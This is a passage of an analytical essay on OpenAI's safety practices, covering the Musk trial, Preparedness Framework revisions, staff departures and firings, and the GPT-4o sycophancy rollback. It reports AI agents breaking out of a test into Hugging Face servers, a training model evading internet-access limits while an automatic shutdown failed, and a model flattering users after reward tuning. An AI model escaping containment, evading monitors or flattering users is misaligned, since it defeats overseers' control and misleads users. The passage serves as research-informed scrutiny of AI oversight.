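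But she also told the jury that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI did. She had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return in November 2023 because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care about safety even less. Asked on cross-examination about the enormous computing power that AI requires, she agreed that OpenAI needed it to develop commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman, by contrast, testified that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

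Murati and Toner made concessions too. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", and Khaleej Times reported that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Toner said the directors who fired Altman were worried less about the safety of ChatGPT than about his leadership, his dealings with investors, and what she called a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

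These statements rule out a popular account that the board fired Altman over a dangerous product. The testimony is still relevant to safety, because a release check consists largely of people telling one another which reviews have taken place and what the reviewers decided. If colleagues can't rely on the chief executive's account of those reviews, that is a safety problem as well as a management problem, even when the model is harmless.

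The trial also produced a list of complaints that Murati had written to Altman, dated September 30, 2022, the same week OpenAI described the release of its image generator as "iterative deployment". *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes from it at length. Murati wrote that staff were under constant pressure to do everything at once and "do it fast", that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that in Altman's view "it didn't matter how we got to this number". This is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure, written by a senior insider long before the lawsuit. But it is one executive's description of her boss's opinion, and the quoted passages are about management and don't mention a safety review.

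Ortutay and O'Brien's report on Altman's testimony includes his general denial that he was dishonest, but no specific reply to the claim about GPT-4 Turbo. Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reported that his lawyers objected afterward to how Molo had questioned him.

### What the verdict decided

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours. On May 18, 2026, they unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final say because the jury was advisory, accepted the finding and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The time limit for suing was three years. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but that the judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

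The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that it also never reached whether Microsoft had helped in any such breach or whether Musk's own conduct should have barred his claims. So OpenAI's victory neither refutes nor confirms Murati's testimony. Safety was also a side issue in the trial. One morning, before the jurors came in, the lawyers were still arguing over which safety questions they could ask, and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, quoted one of the limits: "Issues of extinction are excluded."

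### How the Preparedness Framework works

Besides the joint board, OpenAI has its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, under which it tests a new model for a few abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, assisting hackers, or improving itself until it escapes human control. It rates the model on each ability, and a rating of High or Critical requires extra safeguards.

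The results go to the Safety Advisory Group. In May 2024 OpenAI affirmed that this group makes its recommendations before launch, as *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* notes. That month the board also formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on the risks of powerful AI, according to Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*.

The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so the framework can stop a launch only if someone with authority follows the group's advice. OpenAI also wrote the rules itself and can rewrite them, as it did on April 15, 2025.

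### What changed in April 2025

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Both versions let OpenAI release a very capable model if the safeguards were good enough.

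The most disputed change was the clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's safeguards protect fewer people once a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a weapon and the rival's block 60%. Anyone determined to get help can go to the rival, while OpenAI's legitimate users still put up with refusals and delays.

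Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had called OpenAI's doctrine marketing, thought the clause invited a race to the bottom and showed that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought such a race was already speeding up. If OpenAI keeps to its conditions, there is a limit to how far it can lower its standards. In the example, it couldn't go as low as 60%. But the least careful developer sets that limit, and if every lab adopted a similar clause, one reckless release could lower standards across the industry. A gap in ChatGPT's safeguards would also affect many more people than the same gap in an obscure product.

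OpenAI would judge for itself whether its conditions were met. The most useful condition is therefore the promise to announce any adjustment, because outsiders could at least challenge a decision they knew about.

OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, for instance to swing an election. It said it would handle that risk through its terms of service, which restrict using its models for political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after launch. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called this a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An AI safety researcher outside the company, who wasn't authorized to speak publicly, said the decision was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure in a laboratory and is a vaguer danger than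 a weapon or a cyberattack.

The change follows the logic of iterative deployment by moving a risk from pre-release testing to monitoring after release. That approach is justified when the harm is gradual and the company can see it. Monitoring may catch someone who floods a website with propaganda, but the company might not notice a chatbot gently shifting the opinions of millions of willing users, which breaks no terms of service. By dropping the pre-release test, OpenAI also gives up the chance to find the problem before anyone is exposed to it.

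Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler noticed that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated and noted that the work wasn't strictly required. Other experts praised the updated framework's clearer risk categories and greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

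Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about which models the rules cover. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The DSB's thresholds raised a similar problem. In both cases, a company can avoid a review without breaking the rules by deciding that a model isn't dangerous enough to need one.

The most telling evidence for the constraint test would be a rule that OpenAI changed because it stood in the way of a launch. The new framework came out one day before o3, which looks suspicious, but none of the critics Goldman and Kahn quoted named a model that the old rules would have blocked. The clause about rivals could have gone unused for years. At the time, the revision showed that OpenAI wanted more freedom to release models, but not how it would use that freedom. The Astra models were a harder trial of the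 framework in 2026.

### Moving the safety teams into research

In 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who had defended the company's faster testing a year earlier, left during the merger, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. OpenAI had already disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February.

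*OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that in August OpenAI also dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The entry is AI-generated, so the details deserve some caution. Other teams can run the same tests, but OpenAI lost a group whose main job was to worry about the results.

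Mark Chen, the chief research officer, presented the merger as a way to give safety more influence. He told staff that it was important for safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics answered that a safety team inside the research organization is less independent and less able to delay or block a product.

The launch of GPT-4o in 2024 supports parts of both arguments. The preparedness team was a separate group then, but it still couldn't move the date OpenAI's leaders had set, so critics may be overrating what separate teams achieved. The most useful protection in that launch was the fallback plan the team had agreed on with management weeks in advance, which is the kind of early influence Chen described. But early influence works best on problems people expect. When an unwelcome test result arrives a few days before a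 launch, somebody has to be willing to stop the launch, and Glaese is now responsible for both the research and the safety work that might delay it.

Chen also explained the change in remarks to Wired that Gizmodo quoted. He said OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn", and that the company therefore had bigger problems coordinating its safety work than ever before. Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. Still, Chen's explanation is awkward for the view that iterative deployment was a sincere safety strategy, because by his account the launches sped up first and OpenAI then reorganized its safety staff to keep pace.

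## What have departing safety staff charged, and what does it prove?

Many of OpenAI's safety staff have left since 2024, and some have publicly criticized the company. Jan Leike said it put products ahead of safety. David Robinson said that learning by trial and error was no longer safe, even when the people doing it meant well. Three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said it had punished them for putting safety first. These complaints concern different things, though news coverage tends to treat the departures as one long exodus. Leike's is about what OpenAI's leaders valued, and Robinson's is about whether iterative deployment makes AI safer. The fired researchers' complaint matters because a company can't learn from its mistakes if the people who find them are afraid to talk.

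### Leike and the computing pledge

Leike ran OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team worked on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Both men left in May 2024, the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Leike wrote in his farewell post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they "reached a breaking point". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

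This complaint is easier to check than most complaints about culture because OpenAI had made a numerical pledge. In mid-2023, it promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power. When Leike left, he said the team had struggled to get enough, as Salib recounted in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). Fortune reported that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

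The wording of the pledge gives OpenAI a partial defense. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years, so on a generous reading it had until 2027 to deliver. The 1% to 2% may also be a share of a larger total. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled since the pledge (an invented figure), 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one. That would still be far short of 20%, and because OpenAI closed the team after ten months, the team could never receive the rest.

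The broken pledge is some of the better evidence for the commercial reading, because alignment research and ChatGPT's customers competed directly for chips, and OpenAI was short of them. OpenAI had also tied its hands, in CSET's sense, by announcing a figure that outsiders could hold it to. Missing the target brought bad press but, as far as anyone knows, few other consequences for the company.

However, the pledge was for long-term research. The Superalignment team wasn't responsible for checking whether GPT-4o was ready to launch, and a company could deny such a team chips while still testing its products well. A company that believed in iterative deployment could even have a sincere reason to do so, because on the continuity premise, work on today's models also prepares for much smarter ones, and a separate team for the distant problem is less necessary. But OpenAI made the pledge months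 after Altman published his essay on gradual deployment in February 2023, so its leaders evidently thought then that learning from releases would not be enough.

Altman's later remarks suggest a real difference of opinion about what safety work is. According to Tech Brew, he said in the New Yorker's investigation that his "vibes" didn't fit well with much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would keep running "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Someone only pretending to care about safety would probably have said something more reassuring, though his remarks do little to answer the charge about the missing chips.

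William Saunders, who worked on the same team, made the charge more bluntly. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, summarized his complaint as OpenAI deprioritizing safety to pursue profit. Saunders said he hadn't wanted to end up "working for the Titanic of AI". The comparison fits overconfidence at least as well as greed, since the Titanic's owners presumably didn't expect it to sink.

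### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson quit OpenAI in early October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. His essay is the most direct attack on iterative deployment by anyone who helped carry it out. He spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of the safety reports released with its major models. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the reports for 12 launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on his resignation.

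Robinson described iterative deployment as trial and error, in which OpenAI looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable" (reproduced in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He then cited Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had warned that the rapid acceleration of AI could very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If so, Robinson concluded, the time for trial and error is over, because after some mistakes there may be no next version to improve.

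Altman had treated the danger of having only one chance to get AI right as a reason to release weaker systems early. Robinson thought OpenAI was approaching that situation anyway, with habits formed when its mistakes did little harm.

An example with invented numbers shows what they disagree about. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of a serious failure, and OpenAI learns enough from each release to halve that chance for the next. Suppose also that a failure of the first system would do 1 unit of damage, and that this triples with each release because the systems are more capable. The expected damage from three successive systems is then 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45. It rises by half with every release even though the company keeps getting better at preventing failures. If the damage from a failure grew by only half each time, the expected damage would be 0.2, 0.15 and about 0.11, and iterative deployment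 would be working.

The argument depends on whether OpenAI learns faster than the stakes rise. Robinson's essay, as quoted in the press, gives examples of growing failures but doesn't measure either rate, and OpenAI hasn't published a measurement. An irreversible failure falls outside this comparison because it would end the series of launches. To have a 99% chance of making 12 launches without such a failure, a company could accept a risk of only about 1 in 1,200 on each.

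Robinson's main examples came from testing and training, not from releases. In one, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, after OpenAI had tightened security, a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

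No customer was using these models, so the incidents are poor evidence that releasing AI is dangerous. They are better evidence against OpenAI's fallback of testing the riskiest models only in secure settings, because that approach protects the public only if the settings are secure.

#### A sincere company could fail the same way

Robinson didn't accuse his former colleagues of bad faith. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quoted him calling them smart, hardworking people who "try to make good choices". But he thought that a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" couldn't take enough care. Even if everyone at OpenAI fully believed its safety doctrine, they would still be waiting for failures and then fixing them, and the failures would still get bigger. His criticism is therefore compatible with iterative deployment having been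 a sincere safety strategy, though he thinks it has become a bad one.

Robinson did comment indirectly on motive when he explained why he hadn't stayed to push for change. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". On the learning test, the commercial reading predicts that a company will fix its products but leave its launch habits alone, which is roughly what Robinson described. An overworked company with good intentions might look the same to its staff. Robinson wanted "stronger incentives for safety" from outside the company, which implies that he thought the existing incentives favored speed, whatever people there believed.

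#### The nuclear standard

Robinson wanted AI companies to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping planes in the air or reactors from melting down.

If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. In the training incident Robinson described, the alarm worked but the automatic shutdown didn't, so everything depended on a person noticing. A reactor's designers would want a second shutdown mechanism that didn't share the first one's faults. Independence is harder to achieve with AI, because a capable model blocked by one safeguard may try to bypass the others too.

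There are two good objections to the comparison. Airlines and nuclear operators became safer partly through trial and error, learning much of what they know from crashes and accidents. They also understand their machines better than AI developers do. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave when a pump fails, while AI developers often discover what a model does by running it, which is OpenAI's argument for deployment.

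Robinson's other recommendation partly answers this. He wanted a new science of alignment before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, since researchers still lack a full definition of alignment and a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. But until that science exists, his recommendation amounts to a halt at roughly the present level of capability, which is a much bigger demand than hiring some people from the airline industry.

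OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He said OpenAI was improving security in its research and testing, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators, and monitoring models to catch bad behavior earlier.

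Most of these measures are sensible, and some resemble what Robinson asked for. But most are safeguards that OpenAI strengthened after something had gone wrong, which is the method he was criticizing. The claim about holding models back is a better answer, and OpenAI had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed its safety tests. Since OpenAI had reserved the right to depart from iterative deployment, it and Robinson agree that trial and error has a limit but disagree about whether OpenAI has reached it.

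### The October 2026 firings

A few days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three researchers who worked on safety and alignment. On October 8 they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Each also gave a short account on social media of what OpenAI had told them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reported these accounts.

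| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | The same investigation, and an effort across companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
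| Wang | Safety program management | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also wrote that Balesni had cleared his outside work with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied being the source of a news story about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They feared that the firings and the rumors that followed had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

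OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement reported by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, but it gave no specifics.

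Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went on. If so, an employee could share something in good faith that a manager would later consider a violation. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear, but the researchers would also struggle to point to a rule that allowed what they did.

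Two of the three had helped investigate the company's most embarrassing safety failure, and OpenAI fired them about a month after METR published its report on that failure. This is less suspicious than it looks, because people who investigate a security breach handle unusually sensitive information and have more chances to mishandle it. We would expect the overlap under either account of the firings, so it is weak evidence for both.

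OpenAI's silence about details is somewhat stronger evidence. Companies often have legal and privacy reasons not to discuss why they fired someone, but those reasons don't explain why, according to Korbak, OpenAI gave even him nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three of them with any specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, took a position between the two sides. 爱范儿 reported that he didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but that he thought whether OpenAI was right to take such a serious and potentially damaging step depended heavily on the kind of information involved, and the company hadn't said enough about it.

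#### Agreement on the recommendations

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company, to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups under clear written rules. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

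This agreement is weak evidence, because a company would express it whether it had fired the three people for misconduct or for being a nuisance. Following the recommendations would be harder. On September 12, Altman had promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which would let people whom OpenAI can't fire see its failures. If OpenAI gives METR that access, it will disprove the researchers' worst fear, that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for cutting METR off.

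Nobody has yet shown publicly that the three mishandled any information, or what that information was. Nor has anyone shown that OpenAI's motive was to punish them. ABC News reported that Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests", but that is an inference about other people's reasons. NPR reported that METR, which might know what Korbak had told it, declined to comment. The effect on the remaining staff is also unproved and would be hard to prove, since people who are afraid to speak don't usually talk to reporters about their fear.

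### How far to trust people who left

Former employees are the best witnesses to what they saw. Leike knew how many chips his team could use, and Robinson knew how much time people had to think between launches. Former employees are less reliable about what Altman believed when he approved a launch, and most haven't claimed to know.

In 2024, departing OpenAI employees stood to lose their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would risk that much to settle a score, so his refusal is evidence that he meant what he said. OpenAI abandoned the policy after it became public.

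Robinson's resignation is harder to interpret this way. According to 爱范儿, skeptics online suggested that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. The request is reasonable, and Robinson's disclosure that he had hired a public relations firm is unlikely to have reassured them. But as one of his defenders pointed out, being rich enough to speak freely doesn't make a person wrong. He was also criticizing a system he had helped build, including safety rules he had drafted, and people seldom do that for the sake of their reputation.

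Selection bias is a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI has 100 safety employees and 20 are unhappy with its approach. Half of the unhappy ones leave and say why in public, while only 5% of the contented ones do. The public then hears from 10 critics and 4 satisfied former employees, so critics make up 71% of the people heard but only 20% of the staff.

In August, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's view that departures had decimated the researchers working on the safety of AGI, and listed eight recent ones, including that of OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. That is a serious loss of expertise, whatever caused it. But the number of resignations doesn't show how many people left in protest, since people also leave for better jobs.

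Bias can also favor the company, because employees who share a critic's worries may keep quiet to protect their jobs and shares, and in 2024 some of those who left had signed away the right to complain. Statements by people who stayed are therefore especially useful. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes a warning letter signed by both current and former employees. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favor of slowing the development of the most advanced AI across the industry so that safety work could catch up. Their signatures show that worry about the pace wasn't confined to people with a grievance, though not that the signers distrusted OpenAI in particular.

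Leike had a stake in the dispute he described. He had wanted more computing power for his team, as heads of research teams nearly always do, and hadn't got it. He then joined Anthropic, as Schulman did, and Anthropic is a competitor that benefits when people think OpenAI is careless. But an alignment researcher who honestly believed that OpenAI neglected safety would probably also go to a rival that seemed to take it more seriously, so we'd expect the move either way. The reported 1% to 2% matters more than his motives, because OpenAI could refute it by publishing its records.

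Not everyone left angry. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. He never presented the plan as a rebuke, but it is nearly the opposite of iterative deployment.

Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, counted his exit as another loss for the company. Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and that OpenAI had offered to support his future work. OpenAI then disbanded his AGI Readiness team, the one Rosie Campbell later described in court. His friendly exit is weak evidence of a safety problem, but it suggests that it had become hard to publish candid policy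 research at OpenAI.

Very few of these people have said that OpenAI's argument for deployment was insincere. Saunders came closest, with his charge about profit. Balesni accused the company of putting its own interests first, but over a firing, not a launch. Leike and Brundage both put their names to the 2022 post on what OpenAI had learned from deployment, and when Brundage attacked the company's account of GPT-2 in 2025, he was defending iterative deployment.

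## What does withdrawing a flawed release show?

Robinson complained that OpenAI waits for something to go wrong and then fixes it. Defenders of iterative deployment see such fixes as its purpose, and they have a good example from April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and four days later began a rollback, which means withdrawing a release and restoring the earlier version. The update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of the truth or their own interests.

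### How the update got through

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, explains how the company trained and tested the update.

As with GPT-4, OpenAI trained GPT-4o by rewarding answers that received high ratings. The ratings combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

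An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 1. If the user ratings count for 40% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.76. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. A small change in the weighting reverses what the model learns, and an engineer who tested a smaller change might have seen no problem.

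OpenAI's formal tests didn't catch the fault. The model did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users in a live trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it despite their concerns because the trial users had responded well.

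Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, investigated the same decision for The New York Times. Four employees told them the winning version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said this team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

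The Times account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal tests. But if the account is right, OpenAI's leaders overruled a more specific warning than "slightly off".

The decision to overrule the testers and launch counts against OpenAI, though a sincere company could have made it too. Testers often have vague misgivings, and a company that stopped for all of them would never release anything. The more serious mistake was training the model partly on what users liked and then checking it by asking whether users liked it. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on that check because it flattered users, which left the testers as OpenAI's only independent check.

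### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

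The rollback was fast, but OpenAI replaced the version people were laughing at with one from late March, called GG, that was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman had admitted that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding by going back further. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

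A company that cared only about its reputation would also have withdrawn HH. The update was making OpenAI look ridiculous, and few users could have come to depend on it after four days. If a sincere company would have rolled it back 95% of the time and a commercial one 90% of the time (invented figures), someone who was undecided should become only slightly more confident that OpenAI was sincere, going from 50% to about 51%.

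The second account is better evidence of sincerity than the rollback. OpenAI volunteered that it had launched even though its own testers had sensed a problem, which made the company look worse than a faulty test would have. The programmer Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Employees might have leaked the warning anyway, as some later did, but a company that only wanted to end the coverage could have stopped after the first account.

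### Faults that only a crowd can find

Frazier and Reslan discussed iterative deployment in January 2026, eight months after OpenAI's sycophancy update. Reslan was there to give the company's rationale. Two of OpenAI's written arguments for the strategy are relevant to that update. One is that some faults appear only when a huge number of people use a model, and the other is that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

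OpenAI's later data supports the argument about scale. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team examined a sample of conversations and found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. A test on 200 randomly chosen people would have had about a 13% chance of including even one such user. OpenAI would have needed roughly 4,300 people for a 95% chance, and one conversation wouldn't have taught it much. These users may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, but a company still has to know how its product responds to them.

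People also change how they use a product, and a laboratory can't easily test for uses that haven't emerged yet. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that many users had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier.

The argument about withdrawal is also strong, since OpenAI replaced HH for hundreds of millions of users in about a day. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so testing must be combined with close monitoring and a way to suspend access or roll back. It wrote this after problems with a model in limited use inside the company, which suggests that a lab can learn some of these lessons without involving the public.

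The defense fits the April update less well than it first appears to, because a few OpenAI employees noticed the flattery before the public release. OpenAI had also seen people become attached to chatbots years earlier. In 2020, an app called Replika used its technology to offer artificial friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

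OpenAI acted on what it saw by parting ways with Replika and, in 2021, banning developers from using its tools for adult content. But in 2025 its launch process still had no sycophancy test, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In October 2025, OpenAI announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults. Iterative deployment works only if a company remembers what it learned from earlier products, and much of OpenAI's staff in 2025 had joined after its work with Replika.

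Somebody also has to be looking for the problem. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and the first signs of one of its worst effects reached the company in March, when people emailed Altman and other leaders about the incredible conversations they were having with it.

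### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and to consider letting volunteers try some models early.

GPT-5 is the best evidence that OpenAI was serious about correcting sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, the same kind of tool that had caused the fault. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In an early trial on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

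In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It then expanded its standard pre-launch review to include tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for how the model responds to signs of psychosis or mania. These changes are stronger evidence of learning than the rollback was, because they apply to models before anyone has complained about them.

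The promise to block launches is harder to check. OpenAI had committed to blocking a launch on the basis of imperfect measurements, "even when metrics like A/B testing", which compares two versions in a live trial, "look good". Six months later, it launched GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model had done slightly worse than the October version on difficult test conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. The live trial had pointed to a slight improvement on mental health and worse performance on emotional reliance, but both results were very uncertain.

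Unlike in April, the live trial measured harmful answers as well as popularity, and OpenAI disclosed the declines. The new model was still better on both measures than the August version. OpenAI didn't break its commitment, since it never promised to stop for every small decline, but the episode shows how much discretion that commitment leaves. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether a decline is small. Willison complained that the addendum had "vanishingly little detail" about what OpenAI's tests measured.

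Later models had mixed results. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI began testing models in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. The table shows the share of each model's messages that complied with OpenAI's safety policies, as reported in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

| Model | Conversations about mental health | Conversations about emotional reliance | Conversations about self-harm |
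|---|---|---|---|
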